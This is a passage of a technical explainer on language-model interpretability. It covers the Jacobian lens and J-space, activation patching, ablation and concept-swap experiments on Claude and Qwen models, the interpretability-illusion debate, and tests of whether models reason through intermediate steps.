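The tuned lens hardly uses the activation in the earliest layers. The Anthropic researchers found that its linear map there changes almost nothing, and that its advantage over the logit lens comes from the bias, which is the same for every input and reflects which tokens are common. The tuned lens recovered almost none of the intermediate steps on two of their six sets of test prompts, where the researchers applied the lenses at a position where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

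### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, replaces that training goal with a measurement of cause and effect. If someone nudged the activation at layer l and position t slightly, the final residual stream would change at that position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, with one entry for each pair of an input coordinate and an output coordinate. The J-lens averages it:

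J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J_l h))

The Anthropic researchers took the average across 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, sampled to resemble ordinary training text. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they measured the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise. The logit lens is the special case in which J_l changes nothing. In the two-dimensional example above, J_l would be the matrix that turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), and "spider" would score 1.

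Averaging separates words the model is disposed to say from the word it is about to say here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strengthening spider in the spider sentence raises the score of "8" by 3 points, but only one passage in a thousand is about legs and the effect elsewhere is zero. Averaged over all passages, the effect on "8" is 0.003. Suppose strengthening spider also raises the score of the word "spider" by 0.5 in the one passage out of ten where naming the animal would make sense. That effect averages 0.05, more than sixteen times as large. The averaged Jacobian therefore connects the spider direction with "spider", whereas a Jacobian computed on the spider sentence alone would connect it mainly with "8".

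The lens is most useful when it distinguishes between methods. The Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and tracked how the lens ranked three numbers at the final position. The number 21 reached the top first, about 71% of the way through the model, followed by 42 roughly eight percentage points deeper and 49 only in the last layers. A model that multiplied out the brackets would compute 8 and 34 and would not need 21. The readout therefore suggests that the model added first, though a model could compute both ways at once.

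On all six sets of test prompts, the J-lens ranked the known intermediate steps higher than the other two lenses did. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-hop questions and larger on multilingual prompts, arithmetic and poetry. Even a J-lens averaged over only ten passages beat the other lenses. These scores are good for comparing lenses but not for estimating how often models take intermediate steps. The researchers counted a step as found if it ranked high enough at any layer, which gave each step many chances to count, and they chose only steps with single-token names.

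### The J-space

Each token in the vocabulary has its own J-lens vector at each layer, the direction that most directly raises the token's score in the readout. There are more of these vectors than dimensions in the residual stream, so any activation can be written as a sum of enough of them. But the researchers found that only about 25 are meaningfully active at once in the middle layers. They got this number by adding vectors to their approximation of an activation until the next one improved the approximation no more than a random direction would.

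The J-space is the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. It is not a linear subspace, because adding two of its points can give a point outside it. For example, if the limit were one vector and the J-lens vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the J-space would be two rays from the origin, and the sum (1, 1) would lie on neither. Barez and colleagues use the name for a range of layers. However, the J-space is defined separately at every layer, although the readouts are most informative from about 38% to 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5.

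An activation's J-space component is the nearest point to it in this set. The component never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in activations. For vectors that represent a single concept, the median was 6–7%, and for the intermediate-step probes described earlier, it was typically 10–15%. So at least 85% of what a probe for "spider" picks up usually lies outside the part that the J-lens can put into words. Variance doesn't measure importance, though, and interventions are needed to test whether the small component matters more to the answer than the rest.

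### Which directions averaging selects

An average can be unlike any of the things averaged. In Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, this is the starting point for asking what the J-lens actually picks out. They consider a small nudge to the activation in some direction v and split the size of its averaged effect into three factors:

‖J v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

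The first factor, a, is the average size of the nudge's effect on the final layer, regardless of direction. The other two lie between 0 and 1. The factor ρ_τ measures how much of the effect remains after averaging over token positions, and ρ_c measures how much remains after averaging over contexts. Effects that point in different directions cancel out in both averages.

In a hypothetical example, one direction has an average effect of 10, but the effect varies so much that ρ_τ is 0.5 and ρ_c is 0.1. Its score is 10 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. A second direction has an average effect of only 2, but both factors are 0.9, so it scores 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.62 and the J-lens ranks it higher. The formula doesn't depend on how much an activation varies along v, and Ostrow and colleagues prove that a selected direction can explain an arbitrarily small or large share of the variance. The J-space's small share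 of variance is therefore unsurprising.

They tested the theory on small transformers trained to predict sequences generated from three hidden values. As the theory predicted, a value moved up in the J-lens's order when it lasted longer, changed more slowly from token to token or had a more consistent effect. When the values changed at different speeds, the order was as predicted in every training run at the first layer and in all but one at the second. In four open language models, the J-lens directions were also more consistent across positions and contexts than random directions. The analysis explains the J-lens better than the J-space, because it concerns the strongest directions of the averaged matrix, whereas the J-space consists of sparse combinations of token vectors.

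The J-lens favours concepts whose influence lasts over many tokens and works the same way everywhere, so it should find the topic of a passage more easily than a value the model needs for one calculation and then drops. In the spider sentence, spider is both the proposed intermediate step and the topic, so finding it with the lens doesn't show which of the two the lens has detected. Finding the number 21 in the middle of a sum is better evidence, because nothing else in the prompt is about 21. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants of the lens that favour faster-changing information, which might suit such short-lived values, but they have so far tried them only on their small models and the matching theoretical predictor.

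### Blind spots of word-based lenses

All three lenses describe an activation with single tokens, so a concept without a single-token name appears in fragments or not at all. The J-lens shows "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a document, as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect them. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a reader who sees only "photo" can't tell whether it stands for "photoperiodism" or "photography". A list of tokens also leaves out how concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a model that is retrieving the number of legs a spider has or from one that is representing eight spiders. Methods that describe activations in whole sentences, such as natural language autoencoders, can express more of this, but their descriptions may include fabricated details.

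J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers. The Anthropic researchers don't know whether these layers lack content the model could put into words or the lens fails to detect it. The lens could therefore miss an intermediate step that occurs in these layers.

False positives are harder to notice because a plausible word looks like a discovery. Reading the top ten tokens at 25 layers for each position in a ten-token prompt gives 2,500 entries, so someone who already expects "spider" has many chances to find it. Related words also turn up without any reasoning. When the Anthropic researchers showed the model a list of animals, the J-lens readout after the first word, "shark", already included "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". The word "webs" could bring up "spider" in the same way.

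Finally, the J-lens includes effects on later tokens by design, so a word can rank high because the model is likely to say it soon. This is useful for studying planning. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model ended that line with "fight". But it confounds tests of two-hop questions, because a text that mentions webs will often go on to mention spiders whether or not anyone asks about legs. Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing the word, layers and position beforehand and by comparing prompts that differ only in the question. If "spider" ranks just as high in "The colour of the animal that spins webs is" as in the sentence about legs, the result is consistent with the model identifying the animal before using it. If "spider" also ranks just as high in "The word that rhymes with webs is", where no animal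 is needed, the readout probably reflects an association.

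## Changing the step and watching the answer

A readout can find "spider" in a model's activations even if the model never uses it, so researchers must intervene to test for use. They change an activation, let the remaining layers run as usual, and check whether the answer changes as they predicted.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give an example in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the activation at one layer and position. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the activation at the same layer and position with the stored one. If the model now outputs "Paris" instead of "Rome", something in that activation matters for the answer.

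It's hard to say what, because the activation holds everything the model has worked out at that position, such as the landmark's name, its city and its country. To test a single concept, a researcher can patch along one direction v of length 1. If h_A and h_B are the activations from the two runs, the patched activation is

h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B) v

which gives h_B the strength that v has in h_A and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

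Two simpler interventions need only one run. Ablation removes a direction v from the activation h, turning h into h − (v · h)v. Steering adds a multiple of v, turning h into h + αv. If the spider direction v is (1, 0, 0) and the activation h is (2, 0.4, 5), ablation gives (0, 0.4, 5) and steering with α = 3 gives (5, 0.4, 5).

Ablation tests necessity. If the model can no longer answer "8" once the spider representation is removed, the answer depended on that representation, at least on this question and with the rest of the run unchanged. Steering and patching test sufficiency. If substituting an ant representation produces "6", that change is enough to produce the answer in this context. A predicted new answer is stronger evidence than a lost one, because almost any large disturbance can make a model fail, but few would make it output "6".

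### Swapping the spider for an ant

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* mostly uses a swap, which takes one concept out and puts another in. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors of the source concept, v_s, and the target concept, v_t. The strengths of the two concepts are c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V. These are the amounts of v_s and v_t that together come closest to h. If σ exchanges the two entries of c, the new activation is

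h + V(σ(c) − c)

For example, let v_s = (1, 0, 0) for spider, v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) for ant and h = (2, 0.4, 5). The strengths are c = (1.7, 0.5), because 1.7 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2, 0.4, 0). Exchanging them gives 0.5 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.7 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.52, 1.36, 0). Both vectors are zero in the third entry, so it stays at 5 and the new activation is (1.52, 1.36, 5).

The pseudoinverse is needed because the two vectors overlap. The dot product of h with the ant vector is 1.52, about three times the ant's actual strength, since most of it comes from the spider component.

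A swap only exchanges strengths already in the activation, so it changes nothing if spider and ant are equally strong. Researchers can move the activation further by doubling the change, which in the example gives (1.04, 2.32, 5). But the strengths are then −0.7 for spider and 2.9 for ant, neither of which was in the original activation.

The swap that changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from "8" to "6" covered every token position. The Anthropic researchers then ran swaps on 50 two-hop prompts, replacing the true intermediate step with a random one from the same category. They counted a swap as a success if the model's top answer became the one that fits the replacement. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With 50 prompts, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 40–67% and 56–81%, so the lower rate for Haiku, the smallest of the three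 models, could partly be due to chance.

The vectors may have been wrong on the other 30% of prompts, so the failures there don't show that the model took a shortcut. One question was about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*. "Tchaikovsky" isn't a single token, and swapping the J-lens vector for "tch" with the one for "beeth" did not change the answer from "Russian" to "German". The researchers then built a vector for each full name from the model's activations just before it would say that name. Swapping those vectors changed the answer to "German".

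### Which part of the activation matters

Most of a typical probe for an intermediate step lies outside the J-space. The researchers split these probes into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it, then used each part for swaps on 90 two-hop prompts.

| What they swapped | Answer follows the swap |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
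| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The small J-space part does about as well as the full J-lens vectors. The last row suggests that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. But holding the J-space fixed also keeps the original concept in place, so the 6% partly reflects competition between the two concepts. On two-hop questions, ablating a J-lens vector changed the model's output distribution about twice as much as ablating the matching direction from the logit lens or tuned lens.

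### Plans and strategies

One of the paper's swaps changes a rhyme word rather than a looked-up fact. In a couplet about a soldier, the model's second line was "Prepared to face the coming fight". Replacing the "fight" vector with the "light" vector changed the ending to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* takes this as evidence that the model works out which word should lead up to the planned rhyme. But the "light" vector may just make "morning" more likely by association. Nanda's team failed to replicate the poetry results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda thinks the cause could be the team's own error or the model being weaker.

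The other case is stronger evidence. The prompt showed a series of past choices between A and B, ending in A. One version said the last outcome had made the model happy, and the other said it had made the model sad. Both asked the model to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch, and to reply with one character. At the final full stop, the J-lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these between the versions changed the happy version's answer from A to B and the sad version's from B to A.

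"Switch" means B here only because the last choice was A, so the model must have combined the strategy with the history after the point where the researchers intervened. Nanda found this experiment particularly compelling and had no good alternative explanation for it.

### One vector, many questions

If the France vector stands for France, the model should be able to use it for any question about France. The Anthropic researchers tested this with prompts such as "the capital of France is" and "most people in France speak". They swapped the France vector for the China vector in the same way each time, and the model answered with China's capital, language or continent, depending on the prompt.

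The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four members and four questions for each category. Four members make 12 ordered pairs, so the 16 questions gave 192 swaps. The fitting answer ranked first in 76 of them (40%), and in 101 (53%) at double strength.

Success rates varied widely by category. At normal strength, swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 trials for countries, 34 of 96 for months and animals combined, and none of 48 for number words. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the original answer. Success was more likely when the source concept's vector was strong in the activation before the swap, which is expected because the method only exchanges existing strengths. The researchers suggest that swaps may have failed for numbers because the model does such calculations outside the J-space, or because it represents small numbers in directions that don't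 match the J-lens vectors for their names.

So the experiment supports a shared, reusable representation for countries. It doesn't show that models store every kind of concept this way.

### Readable without being used, used without being readable

Whether the model uses a J-space concept can depend on the task, even when the text is the same. The Anthropic researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages that never named their language, such as Spanish, and asked it to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. For each task, they replaced the concept of Spanish with French at the tokens of the question.

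| Task | Answer without the swap | Answer with the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Say "hello" in it | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Does the passage switch languages? (It contained a French sentence.) | Yes | Yes |

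Across eight passages, the answers to the naming and inference questions changed to match the swapped-in language almost every time, while the other two tasks were largely unaffected. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens readout about equally often in all four tasks. This suggests that the model wasn't using "Spanish" to stay in Spanish when it continued the text, even though the word appeared in the readout.

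One weakness is that the swap covered only the tokens of the question. The activations at the passage still represented Spanish, and the model may have used those to continue the text.

A second experiment doesn't have this weakness, because its swap covered every position. It used text broken into lines of roughly equal width. To continue such text properly, a model has to track how many characters fit on a line. In one example, the model broke the line at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout. A swap that replaced every number in the forties with the matching number in the sixties did not move the line break.

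When the researchers asked how wide the lines were, the model output "46", and numbers appeared in the readout at 20 positions. The same swap changed the answer to "65", though an exact replacement would have given 66. When they asked for the first letter of the width, numbers appeared at even more positions, and the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The pattern held across eleven passages.

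The model must have had the width in some form to break the line correctly. A search of the J-space would have missed it, and a swap there would have wrongly suggested that the width played no role. A failed J-space swap is therefore much stronger evidence against one form of the intermediate step than against the step itself. The researchers think the J-space serves tasks in which the model must report a value or pass it to whatever operation the question calls for, and that routine processing bypasses it. They can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space.

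### Removing the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. To see what the model uses the J-space for more broadly, the Anthropic researchers ablated most of its contents. At each token position, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each, across a range of layers that differed between the light, medium and heavy versions. They spared any token among the ten that the unmodified model was most likely to say next, so that the ablation would not simply stop the model from saying its answer.

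Heavy ablation reduced the model's accuracy on two-hop questions from almost perfect to nearly zero. Its predictions on ordinary text changed much less. The predictions that did change often depended on something the model had inferred from the context, such as the nationality of the botanist a species was named after. The model's continuations were still fluent, but more generic.

The researchers also ran the ablation on a set of fourteen tasks. Scores stayed at or near normal, even under heavy ablation, for:

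- multiple-choice knowledge questions
- finding the odd one out
- extracting an answer from a given text
- classifying sentiment
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical

Scores fell well below those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5 for:

- decoding a Caesar cipher
- completing analogies
- summarising
- answering trivia questions
- two-hop questions
- translating
- writing sonnets

The researchers conclude that the model needs the J-space for flexible reasoning but not for shallow classification, comparison or factual recall. However, the ablated model also lost the ability to answer trivia questions, which are mostly factual recall. In all the tasks it could still do, the answer is one of a few options or already in the text, while the tasks it could no longer do require it to come up with the words itself. The ablation may therefore hurt the model's ability to come up with words as well as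 its reasoning. Leaving the likely next tokens out of the ablation only partly prevents this, because the model may also need to prepare words it will say later.

Results on school mathematics problems are better evidence for the researchers' view. The ablation hurt performance much more when the model had to answer directly than when it could write out its reasoning. We would expect this if written steps can replace values the model otherwise has to hold in the J-space. If the ablation had made it harder to produce words in general, it should have hurt the long written solutions at least as much.

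### Dormant pathways

An intervention can put the model into a state that no ordinary input would produce. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can make a direction look important when the model doesn't normally use it. Their simplest example is a tiny network that copies its input. It turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x), then outputs the sum of 0 times the first entry, 2 times the second and 1 times the third, which is x.

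The first entry varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it dormant. If we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction halfway between these two entries, (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), the hidden activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is exactly the output for an input of 5, even though in an ordinary run all of the information passes through the third entry.

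Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. One test sentence mentions Mary and John going to a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model relies on a signal about the order of the names, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues looked for the signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it produces the desired answer. They measured what percentage of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. Above 100%, the model preferred the wrong name on average.

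| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| One MLP direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction, minus the part that can't affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One residual-stream direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction, minus the part that can't affect what reads it | 127.5% | 63.1% |

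Patching the whole MLP activation slightly helped the model, but patching one direction in it cut the model's preference by almost half. Most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. The residual-stream direction passed the same test, and they argue that patches to the residual stream are less prone to this problem.

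Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. In their view, such directions are simply facts about how the network represents information. When they applied the test to the third entry of the tiny network, (0, 0, 1), which is supposed to be the faithful direction, it counted as an illusion too. The part of it that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5.

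That result depends on using the remaining part at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, the patch gives 5 and the faithful direction passes. But the suspect direction then passes too, because both directions leave the same rescaled remainder, (0, 2, 1)/√5. We therefore can't use the tiny network to settle the dispute. Makelov and colleagues say that the network's division into dormant, disconnected and faithful directions is artificial, since rotating the hidden layer exchanges their roles.

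The disagreement about GPT-2 is more substantial. Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP direction flipped at most 4.2% of answers, and they interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply, in effect, that several parts of a model often share a signal, so a part that consistently shifts the preference by half matters even if it rarely flips the answer on its own.

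Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, suggest a practical check, which is to compare the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the whole activation at the same place. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the rest of the activation has an opposite effect. If the effects in GPT-2's MLP add in this way, the rest of the activation has an opposite effect of about 55 percentage points (−8 − 46.7).

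Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to how researchers train the direction. DAS usually rewards a larger effect without limit, so it selects directions that the rest of the activation would normally counteract. In fourteen models, they instead trained DAS at the last activation before the output to match the effect of changing the whole input, and its results came close to that effect. By their standard, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider a success is somewhat inflated (140.7% against 123.6%). Their check would not flag the suspect direction in the tiny network, because the part and the whole have equal effects there.

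No one trained the J-lens vectors to make swaps succeed, so this source of inflation doesn't apply to them directly. But the J-lens selects directions by their effect on the output, regardless of how much activations vary along them, so it could in principle pick a dormant one. A normal-strength swap partly protects against this because it only has an effect when the source concept is stronger than the target. Steering and double-strength swaps give less protection.

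### Backups and changed routes

Interventions can also miss a step that the model uses. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which researchers ablated the component that normally performed a computation, and other components took over. The answer stayed the same, so the ablated component looked unimportant.

Kang and colleagues found a related problem with written reasoning. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers in steps, such as "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". They then changed a number in one step, so that the step began "611 + 30 =", and checked whether the model continued with 641. It gave the answer that fit the changed number only 21.1% of the time.

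This result may exaggerate how little use the model makes of its written steps, because the intervention apparently changes the process it is meant to measure. When the researchers forced the model to use attention patterns recorded from unaltered runs on other sums, it followed the changed number 73.3% of the time. With patterns from runs they had also altered, the rate was 14.7%. The model apparently reacts to the inconsistency by drawing on other parts of the text. Changes in layers 5 to 19 usually carried through to the answer, while changes in earlier and later layers usually did not.

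The spider sentence has the same weak point, because the word "webs" is still in the prompt after the swap and later layers could recompute "spider" from it. Applying the swap at every position and maintaining it across layers makes this less likely, but also moves the activations further from anything the model would normally produce.

### Making a word more likely to be said

Since each J-lens vector raises the score of a particular word, Nanda considers the "boring hypothesis" that, for some of the results, the intervention only makes a word more or less likely to appear. This is a particular concern in long texts, where saying or avoiding one word can change everything that follows. Nanda also warns that errors in the vectors matter more for interventions than for readouts. Ablation may remove only part of a concept, and steering against the vector to remove the rest also pushes against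 whatever else is mixed into that vector.

Some results can be explained simply by the swap making the new word more likely. When Anthropic researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, it said "Soccer", and after a swap it said "Rugby". In the spider sentence, however, the model says neither "spider" nor "ant", and making "ant" more likely doesn't by itself explain the answer "6".

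An experiment about avoiding a word gives even stronger evidence against the boring hypothesis. The researchers used 63 descriptions that imply something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which implies France. They asked the model to name either the country or a different one, and ablated the "France" vector at different depths. Removing it late, from 75% to 92% of the way through the model, made "France" less likely in both cases, as the boring hypothesis predicts. Removing it earlier, from 38% to 54%, hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made the model about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Ablating another concept of the same kind had a significantly smaller effect. The model seems to need the early representation to avoid the country, which is a different use of the concept from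 saying its name.

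## Ruling out that the changed step is the answer itself

Swapping in the ant vector changed the answer from "8" to "6", but that vector may already contain some "6", so the swap may have supplied the answer directly. A high success rate can't rule this out, because swaps that supply the answer also succeed.

The results of *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026), for example, fit both explanations. The study swapped concepts in five models and counted a swap as clean if the new answer entered the model's ten most likely next tokens and the old answer left them. Between 15.7% and 59.4% of full swaps were clean, depending on the model. Deleting the original concept without adding a new one suppressed the old answer, but brought in the new one at most 5.4% of the time. We would expect this if the model looks answers up, but also if the deleted vector contains some "8", because deleting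 it would lower "8" without raising "6".

### What a shared French direction predicts

Neel Nanda's champagne example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* suggests a broader form of the confound. The vector for Paris might be roughly the vector for France plus a direction for "is a capital city". Both vectors would then share a general French direction, and changing the France vector would change the Paris vector without any chain of inference.

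A small example shows exactly what this account predicts. Suppose an activation has three entries, which measure how French it is, how Chinese it is, and how much it calls for a capital city. France is then (1, 0, 0), China is (0, 1, 0), Paris is (1, 0, 1) and Beijing is (0, 1, 1). If the activation is (3, 0, 1), which is strongly French, swapping France for China exchanges the 3 and the 0 and gives (0, 3, 1).

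In the same activation, Paris has strength 7/3 and Beijing has strength −2/3, so swapping Paris for Beijing adds 3 times the difference between Beijing and Paris, which is (−1, 1, 0). The result is again (0, 3, 1). The two swaps have the same effect because Beijing differs from Paris exactly as China differs from France. If the account is right, swapping the answer should work about as well as swapping the intermediate step, and in the same layers.

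In the simpler form of the confound, the France and Paris vectors merely overlap. Swapping France is then a weaker way of swapping Paris, so it should work at the same depth as swapping Paris directly, or not at all.

If a model works in steps, then before it retrieves the capital, its activations should contain France but little that is specific to Paris. Swapping France at this stage should change the answer, while swapping Paris should have little effect. Once the model has retrieved Paris, swapping France should no longer matter.

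### Depth

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic compared the two kinds of swap over different ranges of layers in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, or about four of the 25 layers sampled. Nanda considers this good evidence against both forms of the confound, because in some layers swapping the intermediate step is much more effective than swapping the answer.

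The result covers only the prompts on which the swap succeeded, about 70% of the total for this model. It is also a median, so some of these prompts may show no gap. We can conclude that the typical success isn't explained by the swap inserting the answer itself, but not that every success involved two steps.

The comparison also assumes that the vectors for steps and answers are about equally accurate at each depth. *MicroLens* (2026) shows why this matters with a prompt in which the model had to give the opposite of "undue". Swapping "undue" for "rural" produced "urban", but only when done in layers 18 to 20. At layer 12, the Jacobian lens (J-lens) read both words as formatting marks, and the swap failed. From layer 21, later tokens already contained the relevant information from the word, so changing it had no effect.

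For another pair, "comfortable" and "unfold", the swap failed at every layer, because the lens detected "comfortable" only after its information had passed to later tokens. So a swap can work only from a late layer because the lens doesn't detect the concept earlier. If the J-lens takes more layers to detect answers than intermediate steps, some of the 17% gap comes from the lens. This is a real possibility for numerical answers like "8", since swaps of number words never succeeded at normal strength in the Anthropic tests.

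An early answer swap might also fail because the model undoes it. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) saw this happen in Ouro-2.6B, a small model that runs the same 48 layers four times. They swapped concepts such as countries and tracked the new answer's rank. In failed trials where they intervened only in the second pass, the new answer reached a median rank of 7, then fell to 44 as the original answer returned to first place. When they intervened only in the last pass, the original answer was already established, and the new one got no higher than a median rank of 11.

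Something similar could happen in Sonnet 4.5 if researchers write in "6" early but leave "spider" in place, because later layers could look up how many legs a spider has and restore "8". The model would still be getting its answer from "spider", so this wouldn't support the idea that the changed step is the answer itself.

### Order

The evidence from arithmetic is stronger. It starts with the J-lens readout for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Claude Opus 4.5, where 21, 42 and 49 reached the top in that order.

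The Anthropic researchers then tested this order by patching with vectors they built without the lens. To change 21 to 30, for instance, they would take the average activation over many prompts in which the first result is 30, subtract the average over prompts in which it is 21, and add the difference at a single layer. If the model then uses the new value, its output should shift from 49 towards 67, which is 30 × 2 + 7.

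Changing the first value redirected the answer at around 71% of the model's depth and had no effect earlier or later. Changing the second value did so at around 79%, and changing the final value did so only in the last few layers. Nanda finds this agreement persuasive because two such different methods would be unlikely to produce the same spurious result.

The first patch failed in later layers, which is the most useful result for ruling out the confound. If the vector that turned 21 into 30 also partly encoded the answer, 67, the patch should also work near the output, where the model turns its activations into scores for the next token. It didn't, so the model has to process the 30 further before it can produce 67.

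In another experiment, on Sonnet 4.5, the researchers swapped in the same number at two different steps. Replacing 42 with 63 led the model to answer 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 led it to answer 133 (63 × 2 + 7). Each new answer had a negligible probability before the swap and was the most likely answer after it. If the vector for 63 contained an answer, it would push the model towards that same answer both times. The France vector could in principle produce the right capital, language and continent through a general association with France, but it is hard to see how 63 could be associated with 70 in one case and 133 in the other.

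These tests cover individual sums, and a model that does sums in steps may still answer questions about countries by association. The boundaries between steps may also be less sharp than they look, because, as Nanda points out, the researchers sampled only some of the layers, and the depths for the first two values are two samples apart.

### A vector built without the lens

The third test uses factual prompts again, with probes averaged over prompts with different clues and questions. Across 90 two-hop prompts, swapping the J-space part of a probe succeeded 61% of the time. Swapping the remainder succeeded 28% of the time, or 6% with the J-space held fixed. The difference between 61% and 28% is unlikely to be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 51–71% and 20–38%.

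Averaging over different questions reduces how much any single answer contributes to the probe. If only one in five prompts about spiders asks for the number of legs, whatever "8" those prompts contribute is diluted fivefold. The test also shows that swaps work with vectors that didn't start out as J-lens vectors.

But averaging doesn't remove a general French direction, because every prompt about France would contain it. The J-space part of a probe also combines up to 25 word vectors, and the method allows one of them to be the vector for the answer. The test is therefore good evidence about which part of the activation drives the answer, but weak evidence that this part isn't the answer itself. For facts, the depth test provides most of the evidence against this confound.

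### The replication on Qwen

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated many of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They fitted the J-lens on 25 passages instead of 1,000. This probably didn't hurt the results much, because the original paper found that ten passages worked almost as well.

Several results held up, at least in part:

- Swapping a concept the model was about to name had a weak but positive effect on what it named.
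- Telling the model to think about something made that thing more prominent in the readout, with moderate success.
- The layers fell into blocks with similar J-lens vectors, though less cleanly than in Claude.
- The lens found the intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts, and swapping them changed the answers.
- Tests with misspelled words also replicated.

Although scores were poor on a test of looser associations, the team counts it as a success too, because their version accepted only one correct word per prompt. They also found tokens that seem to mark the model's attempts to interpret ambiguous sentences.

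On two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate step raised the probability of the new answer. Alone, this would have looked like a weak replication, but the team also swapped the answers directly, and this always worked better. On some prompts examined individually, the two swaps were about equally effective, as the shared-direction account predicts. Nanda therefore doesn't count the result as evidence of two-step reasoning. He suspects that the questions were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris, whose vectors are closely related.

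This problem may be hard to avoid with weaker models. The researchers needed questions that Qwen could answer without writing anything down, and it can probably answer many of those by association. A stronger model can answer harder questions, where such associations are rarer.

Wang and Reid got what looks like a better result on the same model with a lens fitted on 1,000 passages. Swapping the probes for intermediate steps gave the predicted answer on 47 of 90 two-hop questions (52%), which is high given that the model answered only 57 of them correctly without any intervention. Their test of reusing one concept across many questions succeeded in 80 of 192 trials, close to Anthropic's 76. However, we can't tell from either rate whether an answer swap at the same depth would have done better, which is the reason Nanda rejected the team's own two-hop result.

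Wang and Reid removed the concept's direction and the answer's direction separately, using questions that named the concept. Qwen still answered 26 of 36 questions correctly without the concept's direction, and 19 without the answer's. Removing an unrelated word's direction changed nothing, so the concept and answer directions both matter. But Wang and Reid removed each one across the same broad range of layers, so the result can't show which the model used first.

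The arithmetic experiments, like the poetry ones, failed to replicate, and Nanda suggests the same two possible causes, experimenter error and a weaker model. The lens may also work less well on weak models. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* found that it ranked the correct answer lower than the simpler logit lens did at all 11 layers tested, even after being refitted on more text. The arithmetic failure might also be due to the model's vocabulary. Nanda mentions that many models split numbers into single digits, and for such a model, a lens made of single-token vectors has no vector for 21 or 42.

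The arithmetic failure is the more important of the two, because arithmetic provides the clearest evidence that the changed step in Claude is not the answer itself. We should be careful about generalising the sequence until someone finds it in another model.

### When the answer appears first

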